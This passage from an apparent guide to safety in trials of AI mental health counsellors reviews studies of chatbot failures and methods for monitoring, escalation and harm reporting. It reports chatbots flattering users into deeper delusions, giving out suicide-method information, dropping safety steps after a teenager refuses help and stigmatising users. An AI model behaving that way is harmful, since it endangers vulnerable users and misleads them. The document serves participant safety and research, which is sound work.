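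Newer guidelines address chatbots more directly but were not written for trials. The best known is CHART (CHART Collaborative, 2025, *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*). It is meant for studies that put questions to a chatbot and judge the answers, and its 12 items cover the chatbot's version, the prompts, the dates of use and the full replies. It explicitly excludes randomized trials, for which an extension is planned. *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (2026) covers medical research with language models more broadly.

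| Guideline | Use in a trial of an AI counsellor |
|---|---|
| SPIRIT 2025 | Current checklist for the protocol |
| CONSORT 2025 | Current checklist for the results |
| SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI (2020) | Add AI details, but extend older checklists and omit prompts and settings |
| CHART (2025) | Useful for describing the chatbot, but does not apply to randomized trials |

Ko and colleagues, writing in October 2026, found no guideline specifically for randomized trials of generative AI. They recommend that reports identify the base model and any added components, the version and dates of use, how the researchers accessed the model, the system prompt and the settings. CONSORT has long required enough detail about the treatment in every group for others to repeat it. A report that describes the clinician group only as "therapists" does not meet this requirement, however precisely it specifies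 the model.

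## How AI counsellors fail in tests and in public use

A trial team can only protect participants from dangers it has thought of. Researchers find some dangers in tests without patients, by sending a program scripted messages or having a second language model play a patient, and then scoring the replies. Reports of harm from users, families and journalists reveal others. Most of the programs concerned are general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, which people use as counsellors though they were not designed for this. The findings still matter for purpose-built AI counsellors because many run on the same models.

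### A test that therapists also took

A program's failure rate is hard to interpret unless clinicians have faced the same cases. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore and colleagues, 2025) compared the two using ten messages, two for each of five symptoms: suicidal thoughts, hallucinations, delusions (fixed false beliefs), mania (a state of extreme energy and overconfidence) and obsessive-compulsive behaviour. A yes-or-no question determined whether each reply was appropriate. One message came from someone convinced they were dead, and a reply passed only if it told them they were probably alive. Another combined bad news with a factual question whose answer could help someone harm themselves, and any reply that gave the facts failed.

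Sixteen human therapists answered appropriately 93% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 models did so less than 80% of the time, even with detailed instructions drawn from clinical guidelines. The models almost always responded well to mania and were right about 80% of the time on suicidal thoughts, but GPT-4o and the largest Llama model scored about 45% on delusions. Every model invited the person who felt dead to say more, and none told the person that they were alive. A therapist might also want to hear more before challenging such a belief, so the pass mark is strict. The researchers also tested five publicly available therapy and support chatbots, which got about half their answers right. That figure is rough because each chatbot gave only ten answers, but they clearly did worse than GPT-4o.

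In a second experiment, the models read short descriptions of people and answered survey questions, such as whether they would work closely with the person described. GPT-4o gave a stigmatising answer 38% of the time and the largest Llama model 75%. Stigma was greater towards schizophrenia and alcohol dependence than towards depression. Moore and colleagues caution that survey answers may not predict how a model treats a patient.

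Whether a chatbot outperforms clinicians can depend on which clinicians it is compared with. *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*, a systematic review, describes a 2025 test in which three chatbots judged how suitable various replies to suicidal people were. Lower scores meant closer agreement with suicide specialists. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 36.7, better than trained mental health professionals. ChatGPT-4o scored 45.7, about level with counsellors who had a master's degree, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 54.5, about level with untrained school staff. All three rated replies as more appropriate than the specialists did. The test did not measure whether the chatbots could write good replies themselves, which is a different skill.

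*Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* summarises a study of veterans in which three chatbots rated suicide risk lower than mental health staff did in the most acute cases and higher in the least acute. GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran. A trial could not rely on such a program to call for help, because staff who receive an alarm about everyone cannot tell who needs them first.

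Developers have since replaced all of these models. The newer tests described below cannot show whether current models have caught up with the 16 therapists, because they use other cases and the clinicians involved wrote scenarios or scored replies but did not answer as counsellors.

### Suicide risk: noticing it and acting on it

In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had language models play ten users whose suicide risk ranged from none to immediate, and generated 90 conversations between these users and GPT-4o, GPT-5 or Gemini 3. Six clinicians with 8 to 21 years' experience, all employed by the mental health company Spring Health, rated the conversations on five aspects of safety, with three clinicians rating each one. Of their ratings, 23.9% were "high potential for harm" and 30.7% were "best practice". Most of the rest were for replies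 that were flawed but unlikely to hurt anyone.

Clinicians found that the chatbots had missed the risk completely in only 1.5% of the ratings for detection. But in 53.3% of the ratings for the next aspect, they found that the chatbot had failed to establish whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe. In about 15% of the ratings for guiding users to human care, the chatbot had given no valid 24-hour crisis service, and in about 4% of those for keeping within an AI's limits, it had shared information about suicide methods.

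The percentages make these judgements look more clear-cut than they are. The clinicians disagreed about a quarter of the time, and most often one chose "best practice" where another chose "high potential for harm". If only one clinician reviews the worrying conversations in a trial, the review will miss any problems that clinician tends to overlook.

Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Teen*, tested much newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. Twelve clinicians with a median of nine years' experience helped design the test. It used 983 versions of 106 scenarios involving teenagers aged 13 to 17. The versions differed in how much the teenager disclosed, whether they accepted help and whether they pushed back when the chatbot set a limit. One language model played the teenagers in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots, and another scored the replies on 22 safety criteria.

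The overall failure rate was 43.3%. It fell to 24.9% when the chatbots had a system prompt that gave the user's age range and told them to put safety first. Without that prompt, the rate ranged from 14.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates exaggerate how often a single conversation goes wrong, because a chatbot failed a criterion if it failed in any of a scenario's roughly nine versions. When Mock and colleagues compared individual versions, the failure rate without the prompt was 19.9% when the teenager accepted help and 23.7% when the teenager declined it.

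The prompt corrected some faults far better than others. It reduced failures over emotional dependence from 54% to 15%. With or without the prompt, the chatbots failed in 52% of cases with indirect signs of suicide risk and in about three quarters of cases involving self-harm. Even with the prompt, they failed the criterion on diagnosing mental illness in 60% of the cases where it applied.

The working notes that some models write before they reply partly explain these failures. Mock and colleagues examined the notes of nine chatbots. When the notes mentioned a risk but did not include every step that the criterion required, 58% of the replies failed, compared with 66% when the notes missed the risk and 14% when they included every step. The researchers acknowledge that the cases in which a model spots the risk may be easier. In another 6% of cases, the notes mentioned the risk but then dropped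 or postponed a necessary step, almost always because the teenager had already refused help. A safety protocol therefore has to assume that the program may stop offering help after one refusal.

### Delusions and mania: failures that grow during a conversation

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, followed conversations turn by turn. Each simulated user had one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) and one of six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed or relying on the chatbot for companionship. They ran every combination three times on each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. A language model scored how concerning the replies were, from 1 to 10.

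Concern rose as conversations went on. It was highest, and rose fastest, with psychosis and mania, and was lowest with obsessive-compulsive disorder. The mania result seems at odds with that of Moore and colleagues, whose models almost always answered mania messages well. The two studies used different models and scoring, but conversation length is probably part of the reason, because a program can respond sensibly to one grandiose message and still go along with the plan eight messages later.

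The researchers also tested whether one bad reply leads to others. They replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's replies over the next five turns were then safer by about 0.4 points on average. The effect is small, but it suggests that it helps for a trial team to intervene early instead of waiting for an obvious emergency.

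The simulated users were told to provoke a failure and could stop once they succeeded, so these scores do not estimate how chatbots behave with ordinary users. The scoring is also noisy. Clinicians' ratings of the same exchange correlated at only 0.41 with one another and at 0.49 with the language model's. Microsoft employs one of the lead researchers and paid for the clinicians' ratings, and its own chatbot, Copilot, was not among the nine tested.

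### Eating disorders: requests that sound ordinary

People with eating disorders may ask for help that will harm them, because they can experience weight loss as a personal goal rather than a symptom. *Safer for Whom?* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested GLM-5.2, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6, three models that anyone can download, on 97 real questions from an online eating disorder forum. The questions often used the community's slang, which would alert an informed reader. The researchers sent each question alone and then with 16 short user profiles. A language model judged the replies for seven kinds of harm, from unsuitable diet advice to help with hiding symptoms.

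High-risk replies were about twice as common when the question came without a profile. Profiles that openly mentioned an eating disorder raised safety scores by 10 to 14 points out of 100. The models could evidently answer more cautiously, but often didn't when slang was the only clue. Safety also varied with the user's race, gender and especially body size, in a pattern that fits the stereotype that eating disorders mainly affect thin white women. Giving the program each participant's history at the start of a trial should therefore make its replies safer, though in the teenage test such information did little to improve responses to indirect signs of suicide risk.

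### Whether newer models do better

Newer models are generally safer, but the improvement is uneven. In the test by Weilnhammer and colleagues, later versions scored better than earlier ones from the same developer, except for xAI's Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02, almost the lowest (safest) score possible, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02. Because Anthropic's models had played the users and done the scoring, the researchers repeated Claude's test with an OpenAI model in both roles. Claude's score rose to 1.9, which was still the lowest. The models tested in SAFE-Teen were newer still, but they missed half of the indirect signs of suicide risk.

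| Test | Programs | Cases | Main result | Did clinicians answer the same cases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues | GPT-4o and Llama models | 10 messages | Under 80% of replies appropriate | Yes: 16 therapists, 93% appropriate |
| Bentley and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 3 | 90 conversations | 23.9% of ratings "high potential for harm" | No |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 9 chatbots | 810 conversations | Most concern with psychosis and mania | No |
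| Mock and colleagues | 18 chatbots | 32,555 conversations | 43.3% failure, or 24.9% with a teen-safety prompt | No |
| Wang and colleagues | 3 downloadable models | 97 questions | Twice as many high-risk replies without a user profile | No |

### What simulated patients miss

Simulated patients tend to be easier to treat than real ones. Kuhlmeier and colleagues found no overtly unsafe reply in their counsellor's simulated sessions. But they also report that their artificial users probably cooperated more than many real ones would, and that the counsellor's crisis protocol was never triggered, so the sessions did not test it. Simulated patients can also stray from their script, which makes the test easier if a user meant to be guarded speaks openly. In the suicide study, clinicians' ratings of how openly the users disclosed their risk matched the instructions only 36.5% of the time.

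The tests are also short. Conversations ran to 10 turns in one study and 20 exchanges in another, usually with no earlier history. Real users return for months, often to a program that stores what they've told it, and two hazards in particular develop over that time.

One failure is excessive agreement, which researchers call sycophancy. Language models tend to side with the user because developers train them partly on what users like. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) describes how this might strengthen a delusion. The chatbot agrees with a suspicion, the user takes this as outside confirmation and states the belief more firmly, and the chatbot adapts to the firmer version. Each reply may seem warm, so a judge who scores replies separately could pass all of them. One study in the review found that chatbots were more likely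 to reinforce delusions that users only hinted at than ones they stated openly.

Therapists are supposed to deliberately depart from a patient's view at times to show that others are possible. *The Digital Mirror* (Cavalera, Frisone and colleagues, 2026) calls these moments "calibrated mismatches". Patients may not enjoy them, so satisfaction is a poor measure of safety. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 92% of the young people who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot called it somewhat or very helpful, but the researchers warn that this may reflect the chatbots' flattery. Of these young people, 63% had told nobody that they used one, which made it harder for a parent or doctor to notice a problem.

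The other slow hazard is dependence, in which a person relies on the program so heavily that they withdraw from other people or neglect their responsibilities. A language model playing a patient can't show this harm directly because it has no real relationships or responsibilities to neglect. Some researchers still try to measure deterioration in simulated users. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites a simulation called EmoAgent, in which 34.4% of interactions with popular character chatbots left the simulated user worse on symptom scales such as the PHQ-9. That figure reflects how a language model fills in a questionnaire while in character and is not a rate of harm to people.

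Studies of real users leave it unclear whether chatbots cause dependence or attract people who are already struggling. Diel and colleagues describe a study that surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but not the reverse. In a randomized trial with 981 participants, the experimental manipulation had no significant effect, though participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. The questionnaires are also weak, since many just adapt scales for smartphone or internet addiction.

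Taking a program away can also hurt its users. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, 58 of its users gave interviews and compared the loss to a death. A trial that gives people an AI counsellor for eight weeks and then switches it off needs a plan for what happens to them afterwards.

### Case reports and lawsuits

Journalists have reported suicides and delusions after long conversations with chatbots. Bentley and colleagues note that several lawsuits allege a chatbot caused or contributed to a suicide by encouraging it and discouraging the person from seeking help. Courts have not yet ruled on these allegations, according to Diel and colleagues. Legal complaints give one side's account, and news stories often depend on what a grieving family knows.

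Such accounts cannot show how common the harm is. ICT&health's *Generative AI and mental health* (2026) reports on an analysis of 71 news articles, which covered only 36 cases in total. Nobody knows how many similar cases went unreported, or how many vulnerable people had equally long conversations and came to no harm or felt better. Dividing 36 by the nearly one billion people who use these chatbots would therefore not give a meaningful rate of harm.

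Reported cases of harm cannot establish that a chatbot was the cause. Many people in crisis now talk to a chatbot, and some of them would have died whatever they used. Some deaths would therefore follow chatbot conversations even if chatbots had no effect, or prevented more deaths than they caused. To find out whether chatbots raise or lower the risk, researchers need to compare users with similar people who did not use one. Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), who reviewed media reports of psychiatric harm, conclude that only systematic research and formal safety monitoring can show whether the reported cases match real patterns of risk.

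A single authentic transcript in which a chatbot encourages self-harm proves that this can happen, which is reason enough for a safeguard. Transcripts can also show how a conversation went wrong. According to Tech Policy Press' *We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health*, Moore decided after the study with the ten messages that simulations were not enough, and turned to real chat logs to find out whether the person or the program drives a delusional conversation. In one set of interviews, researchers spoke to nine people who had been through what they or the researchers called delusional spirals. Most people who have such a conversation at home have nobody watching, whereas trial staff can step in, as they did in the trial of the chatbot Therabot.

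### Developers' figures on users in crisis

Developers can see far more conversations than any researcher. Bentley and colleagues report OpenAI's estimate that about 1.2 million people a week indicate a suicide plan or intent while using ChatGPT. Diel and colleagues appear to cite the same estimate, as about 0.15% of users, but describe it more broadly as covering signs of severe distress, including suicidal thoughts and delusions. Together, the two figures imply about 800 million weekly users.

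The count comes from OpenAI's own software, which outsiders have not checked. Because few users are in crisis, even a small error rate can greatly distort the count. If the software wrongly flagged just 0.1% of the users who were not in crisis, it would produce about 800,000 false alarms a week, two thirds of the reported total. It would also miss people who only hint at their intentions, and chatbots respond badly to such hints in tests.

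Even a perfect count of people in crisis who use ChatGPT would not show how many of them it helped or harmed. The figure is still useful for planning, because it means that any AI counsellor with enough users will meet people at risk of suicide, whatever its entry criteria. Comparing companies is harder, since each can define a crisis in its own way. In an August 2026 paper summarised by the medical information service epocrates, McBain and colleagues propose that everyone separately report crises, requests for clinical help, and broader emotional or social use.

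### How often harm happens

How often AI counsellors harm users remains unclear, according to the broadest survey of the subject so far, a review by Diel and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in August 2026. The review covers 119 papers found in searches up to November 2025. It lists 22 types of risk and harm, but these come from the 32 papers that discuss harm in general terms without new data. Thirteen of those papers raise data security and privacy, twelve raise false information and nine raise sycophancy. These counts show which risks worry researchers but don't measure what happens to users.

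Of the review's 29 papers with evidence on using chatbots for mental health support, 18 test replies to prepared messages or cases. These tests cannot show whether a bad reply hurts anyone, since a user may ignore it. The only survey among the 29 papers suggested that regular users seldom come across harmful content. The evidence on delusions is even weaker, since six of the seven papers on the subject are theoretical. The reviewers left out research on benefits and did not grade the quality of the papers, and they warn against concluding that chatbots do more harm than good. In *AI Chatbots For Mental Health*, a panel at the National Academy of Medicine judged that chatbots are probably harming some people, but that nobody can measure how much.

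To get a rate, researchers would have to follow a known number of users over a set period and record what happened to all of them. Only two of those 29 papers studied conversations between patients and chatbots. Diel and colleagues add that randomized trials designed to study harm are often unethical. The best available substitute is a treatment trial in which researchers record harm as carefully in the AI group as in the human group.

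## How to keep participants safe during a trial

A trial team knows who its participants are and can phone them, which the operator of a public chatbot usually can't do. Few teams have made much use of this. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of purpose-built AI counsellors. Most developers had adapted the model or its instructions to make it safer, but only a few had anyone watching the conversations. Two studies formally monitored adverse events, and none defined the term. A safety protocol sets out in writing, before the first participant joins, what counts as an adverse event and who will watch the conversations.

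### Admitting the program

The program should pass a test before any participant talks to it. The developers of a generative version of Woebot ran it with up to 42 invented users and required that it never give clinical advice, a diagnosis or offensive language. According to Olisaeloka and colleagues, it broke none of these rules. The researchers still recorded four cases of undesired behaviour in the trial, including a message that endorsed being hungover after drinking. The rules also only prohibited behaviour, so they did not require the program to ask about suicidal thoughts, which programs in the tests described earlier often failed to do.

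*Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) describes a check for such omissions. One language model reads each message from a simulated patient, together with the exchange before it, and decides whether the patient is in immediate danger. If so, another model checks whether the counsellor's reply followed a four-step action plan.

Software that flags suicide risk needs its own test. In *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026) tested a separate language model that screened conversations with a chatbot called Sona, using conversations that four clinical experts had labelled. The model raised an alert for all 58 conversations with active suicidal thoughts and for only two of the 309 with no sign of a crisis. With 58 cases, the true detection rate could still be as low as 94%, and the comparison left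 out ambiguous conversations, which are harder to classify.

Entry criteria for the AI should set minimum standards for detecting risk, responding to it and delivering the alert. The team should test the exact version it will freeze for the trial, in the language participants will use. Clinicians can answer the same cases to provide a benchmark.

### Screening, and the people it leaves out

Most trials exclude suicidal people. *The Prevalence and Incidence of Suicidal Thoughts and Behavior* cites reviews in which 60% to 90% of digital trials for depression and anxiety excluded people because of suicide risk. PSY-CHAI, for example, excluded people who had a significant risk of suicide, had attempted suicide in the past three months, or scored 20 or more on the PHQ-9 (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026, *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety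 disorder*).

Excluding suicidal people lowers the risk on the day of enrolment, but *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide* points out that someone who is not suicidal at enrolment may become so within days. At the end of PSY-CHAI, 11 respondents (9.8%) reported suicidal thoughts despite the screening. A trial that excludes suicidal people therefore needs a crisis plan just as much as one that admits them.

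The larger problem with excluding suicidal people is that the riskiest use goes untested, so a health service would adopt the program with no evidence on how it treats them. Other digital trials have shown that recruiting them is feasible. *Effectiveness of a Web-Based Self-Help Program for Suicidal Thinking* enrolled Australian adults who currently had suicidal thoughts and excluded only those with a recent attempt or a history of psychosis. *Adherence and efficacy outcomes in young Australians with suicidal ideation* reports a three-group app trial in young people. Neither trial tested a language model that writes its own replies, so they do not show that such a program would be safe.

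A trial could enrol participants in stages, beginning with people who have no current suicidal thoughts. If staff answer the alerts on time and the program misses no disclosure, the safety board could then admit people who sometimes wish they were dead but have no plan or intention of acting. A later stage could include people with active suicidal thoughts who already have their own clinician. Anyone in immediate danger needs emergency care instead of a trial.

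The control group would have to change in the later stages. *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide* cites a consensus statement that people at significant risk should not enter placebo-controlled trials, so the team could then randomize people only between the program and the clinicians. Evidence of assay sensitivity would have to come from a third group of lower-risk participants.

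Some protocols also remove people who become suicidal after enrolling. In *Effectiveness of the Wellness Together Canada Portal*, researchers withdraw anyone who reports suicidal thoughts at a follow-up assessment. In a trial meant to measure harm, this would exclude the people whose outcomes matter most. It is better to change or stop their treatment, find them other care and keep measuring how they do.

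### Consent, privacy and a plan for each person

Participants should know before they sign that something they disclose may lead to a phone call from a stranger. Glasner and colleagues interviewed seven people who had triggered an alert on Sona. They generally welcomed the contact, but it surprised several, including some who remembered reading that it might happen. One suggested explaining it on a separate page at sign-up instead of in a line in the terms of service. Another felt uneasy giving an emergency contact's number to someone who rang without warning.

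The consent form should state when staff are on duty and when they would contact relatives or emergency services. It should not imply that somebody is always watching. But people who know that mentioning suicide will prompt a call may keep quiet about it. Glasner and colleagues suggest reserving direct contact for the more serious disclosures, which might make people less wary.

Privacy measures can also work against safety. One program in the review by Olisaeloka and colleagues was to keep all data on the user's own device, where nobody else could read it or notice a crisis. In *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*, a study of a counsellor that worked by voice and text, two researchers read anonymized transcripts. People reading such transcripts can spot a fault in the program, but they can't phone the participant unless someone holds a key linking transcripts to names. A trial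 needs such a key, along with a short list of people who may use it and a log of every use.

At enrolment, staff should draw up a crisis plan with each participant. The plan lists their phone number and address, whether they prefer calls or texts, whom to contact in an emergency, who already treats them and which crisis service covers their area. It also describes their warning signs and what has helped before.

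Contact details deserve care because participants at risk can be hard to reach. In the first phase of the Sona study, clinicians telephoned 81 people who had reported suicidal thoughts on a questionnaire and reached 25 (31%). In the second phase they added text messages and reached 73 of 172 (42%). A test call before randomization would expose wrong numbers and let participants save the number staff will use. Most of the people the clinicians reached were already in mental health treatment, so a participant's own therapist may often be the best person to involve.

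### Three ways of watching the messages

| Method | Main protection | Main gap | What the trial then tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review before sending | Stops a harmful reply from arriving | Slow, and depends on an alert reviewer | The program and its reviewer together |
| Human review afterwards | Finds repeated faults and slow hazards | Too late for a crisis | The program |
| Automatic alerts | Bring a human quickly | Miss risks the software does not recognise | The program, plus human care for some people |

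Having a clinician review each message before it is sent suits weekly written feedback, but in live conversation it would keep people waiting. A clinician who has approved hundreds of sound messages may also stop reading closely. Review changes the treatment too, because patients receive the combined work of a program and a clinician. In PSY-CHAI, a psychologist checked every AI message and altered none. That makes the trial better evidence of how the program would perform alone, but not conclusive, because a fault that occurs once in several hundred messages may not have come up yet. A team that reviews messages should keep every original draft, log each edit with the reason for it, and report how many drafts would have been unsafe.

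When staff read conversations only afterwards, participants receive the program's replies unchanged. In *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*, researchers read transcripts twice a week, so a disclosure that the software misses can go unread for three or four days. This method is better suited to problems that develop slowly, such as excessive agreement and dependence.

Automatic alerts are the fastest option. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026) describes a system in which a second language model reads each conversation as it happens. When it detects active suicidal thoughts or another danger, the software pauses the chat, displays crisis lines and notifies the user's own therapist. Sona's screening model read the transcript only after the conversation ended, so a long conversation delayed the alert. Some trials use simpler triggers, such as the list of words related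 to self-harm in *Proactively Delivered Digital Mental Health Support for Health Care Workers*, which sets off a message with crisis resources. Such a list will miss people who only hint at self-harm.

When monitoring software raises no alerts, there may have been no harmful content, or the software may have missed it. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* reports no alerts for harmful content during a pilot study of a chatbot used in group CBT. Staff can check whether the software works by sending test messages from dummy accounts and reading a random sample of conversations that raised no alert. Low alert rates in pilots that exclude high-risk people are also a poor guide to how many staff a trial needs. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants triggered an alert and none needed a phone call, but the researchers had excluded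 suicidal users.

For live conversation, the best arrangement is probably automatic alerts backed by a clinician on duty, with people reading a sample of transcripts later. The clinician's calls to participants then become part of the treatment. One Sona user said the outreach made them feel that people were concerned, and that this felt good. The team should log all such contact, or it may credit the program with a benefit that came from the clinician.

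### Who calls, and how soon

According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Suicidal Ideation and Behavior* (2022), a research team that learns of an immediate suicide risk has a duty to follow it up promptly. A trial's protocol has to specify who will follow up and how soon.

In *Comprehensive artificial intelligence-assisted mental health program for university students in China (CAMPUS)*, any positive answer on the suicide questionnaire sends an alert to trained staff and a designated safety officer, who decide whether the student needs to be assessed that day. If the student has no current intent, feasible plan or preparations, staff make contact within 24 hours and a licensed professional completes an assessment within 48 hours. If risk is imminent, the protocol for *A Women-Centered Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depressive Symptoms (the 3D Program)* requires a clinical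 assessment the same day and referral to emergency or crisis services.

Clinicians on Sona's team first tried to reach people an average of about 11 minutes after an alert, and took 58 minutes at most. Whoever took the case marked it with an emoji in the team's chat channel, so that nobody wrongly assumed a colleague was handling it. Software then sent reminders until the clinician had documented the outcome. On the phone, the clinician asked four questions about recent suicidal thoughts and past attempts. If the person answered yes to any of them, the clinician asked a fifth, about whether they were having suicidal thoughts at that moment.

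The response times look better than they are because they measure the first attempt at contact, which often failed. In the second phase, the researchers could also calculate them for only 91 of 284 alerts. Staffing was another weakness because clinicians were off duty at weekends, when the study recorded 1% of the questionnaire alerts but 16% of the alerts from conversations. The team could schedule questionnaires for staffed hours, but could not control when people used the chatbot.

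A trial can schedule staff for all the hours the program is open, or limit the program to hours when staff are available. *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* limited the chatbot to scheduled sessions to standardize their timing. The same restriction would eliminate the weekend gap in staff cover, but participants would lose round-the-clock access.

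Several safety steps failed for one Sona user. This participant reported suicidal thoughts at the start of the study and did not respond to calls, texts or emails. A month later the follow-up questionnaire raised another alert, and this time the participant answered by text, describing current suicidal thoughts and concrete plans. The participant declined to make a safety plan, and the clinician could not reach the emergency contact. The clinician then asked the county crisis service for a welfare check, and police visited. The participant denied intending suicide and stayed at home, and the crisis service followed up.

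Clinicians never reached 56 people in the first phase, but 48 of them later chatted with Sona again. When staff cannot reach a participant by phone, a program may therefore be able to pass on a request to answer.

The escalation route can fail. *Relic and Gumi* (2026), a paper on a conversational agent, recommends a pre-approved fallback reply and a record of the failure for human review. The program must never claim to have contacted help when it hasn't. Staff should also record what happened after each alert. The records in *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026), a study of AI interviewers, include referral messages and cases awaiting review, but not response times or whether a clinician followed up.

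### What counts as harm

An adverse event is any harm to a participant during a trial, whether or not the treatment caused it. The definition includes flu and broken ankles, but it means staff don't have to guess the cause before reporting an event. A clinician who doesn't know the participant's group can later judge whether the treatment was responsible.

An event is serious if it causes death, threatens life, puts someone in hospital, leaves a significant disability or involves another medically important condition. For psychological treatment, the 3D Program adds suicide attempts, imminent suicidal or homicidal intent, self-harm that needs medical treatment and severe mental deterioration. "Serious" does not mean "severe", so a severe panic attack may not count, but an unplanned night in hospital does, even if the patient soon feels well.

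Narrower definitions of an adverse event miss some harms. *A conversational agent as a virtual therapist for patients diagnosed with schizophrenia* counted only deterioration in a participant's mental state, which would leave out someone who fell physically ill after following a program's medical advice. Even the broad definition excludes near misses. If a program praises a plan to stop medication and the participant keeps taking it anyway, no adverse event has occurred, but the team needs to know. It should count dangerous replies by the program and dangerous remarks by clinicians separately from adverse events.

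Milder harms seldom get recorded on an adverse-event form unless someone asks about them. PSY-CHAI used the Negative Effects Questionnaire, in which participants mark which of 20 unwanted effects they had and whether the treatment or something else caused them. About 47% of respondents reported more anxiety, and 44% reported that old, painful memories had resurfaced. Exposure exercises are meant to be uncomfortable, so these figures do not measure lasting damage. Because the questionnaire predates AI counsellors, a trial should add questions about problems such as relying too much on the program. One participant in *Effectiveness of a Mobile App Intervention for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms* made that complaint unprompted about a much simpler app.

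Differences in how researchers ask about adverse events probably explain much of the variation in reported rates between trials. *The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions* lists several trials with no adverse events and one in which 32% of people in online treatment for body dysmorphic disorder reported mild ones, compared with 13% of those in supportive therapy.

Deterioration, a worsening larger than measurement error can explain, comes from the symptom scores themselves. The usual threshold is

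reliable change = 1.96 × SD × √(2 × (1 − *r*))

where *r* is the questionnaire's reliability, from 0 to 1. PSY-CHAI's SPIN scores had an SD of 11.07 and a reliability of 0.89. The typical error in one score is 11.07 × √0.11, or 3.7 points. A change involves two scores, each with its own error, so its typical error is √2 times as large, or 5.2 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 10.2. Since SPIN scores are whole numbers, a rise of 11 points or more counts as deterioration, close to NHS England's threshold of ten.

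The threshold has several blind spots:

- About 2.5% of people whose anxiety has not changed will cross it by chance, or two people in a group of 88. Only a difference between the groups is informative.
- The SPIN stops at 68, so nobody who starts at 58 or above can get worse by 11 points.
- PSY-CHAI's reliability figure reflects how well the questions agree with one another at one sitting. If reliability over time were 0.80, the threshold would be nearly 14 points.
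- A person can grow less socially anxious and more depressed. The team should make the same calculation for the PHQ-9.

Weekly questionnaires, and a phone call to anyone who stops answering, help to catch people who leave because they feel worse.

### Looking equally hard in both groups

A program leaves a complete record of its mistakes, but the only record of a therapist's session is often the therapist's own notes. In *Transdiagnostic metacognitive therapy compared to disorder-specific cognitive behavioral therapy for anxiety disorders*, a trial of human therapy, the therapists watch for suicide risk during treatment and report serious events. They are in a good position to notice a crisis, but are much less likely to notice or report that they made one worse.

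Suppose that the program and the therapists each treat patients for 300 hours and each make three dangerous remarks in that time. If reviewers read every chat but hear only a tenth of the therapy sessions, they can expect to find three remarks from the program and 0.3 from the therapists. The program will look ten times as dangerous even though the two are equally safe.

Trials should record every session in both groups, with consent, and give raters an equal sample from each. If the therapists work in writing, the same software can screen their messages for signs of risk. Participants in both groups should answer the same questions about harm on the same days, and someone other than their therapist should ask them. In *Efficacy of blended digital and face-to-face psychotherapy compared to enhanced psychotherapy*, therapists complete a checklist of side effects at sessions 1, 5, 10 and 15.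 This fixed timetable is easy to copy, but patients may be reluctant to tell their therapist that the therapy is hurting them.

Clinicians may object to having their sessions recorded, and recording may make some of them more careful than usual. Leaving their sessions unrecorded is worse, because nobody could tell whether the program was more dangerous than the clinicians or its failures were just easier to detect.

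### The safety board and its stopping rules

An independent safety board reviews harm while the trial is running. Its purpose is to keep participants safe and protect the validity of the data, according to *Issues to Consider in Intervention Research*, from the US National Institute of Mental Health. The board in *Existential distress in advanced cancer*, a psychotherapy trial, consists of independent researchers with clinical and statistical expertise. For a trial of an AI counsellor, the board also needs a member who understands the software. Nobody on the board should have a financial interest in the software.

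Some faults, such as a reply that encourages suicide or an alert that never arrives, justify a pause after a single case. The clinician on duty must have the authority to switch the program off without waiting for a meeting. The same standard should apply to therapists, but the response can differ. A therapist who misses a clear disclosure endangers their own patients, whereas a fault in the program may affect everyone who uses it. It is fair to suspend one therapist for a missed disclosure but the whole AI group for a program fault, provided clinicians take over those participants' care.

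Other rules depend on counts of serious events. Suppose two groups of equal size have had eight serious events between them. If the treatments are equally safe, each event is equally likely to fall in either group, and seven or more of the eight would fall in the AI group only 3.5% of the time (9 in 256). A board might agree beforehand to pause the trial if that happens. Checking after every event makes a false alarm more likely, but a short pause does far less harm than a missed danger.

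### What small numbers cannot rule out

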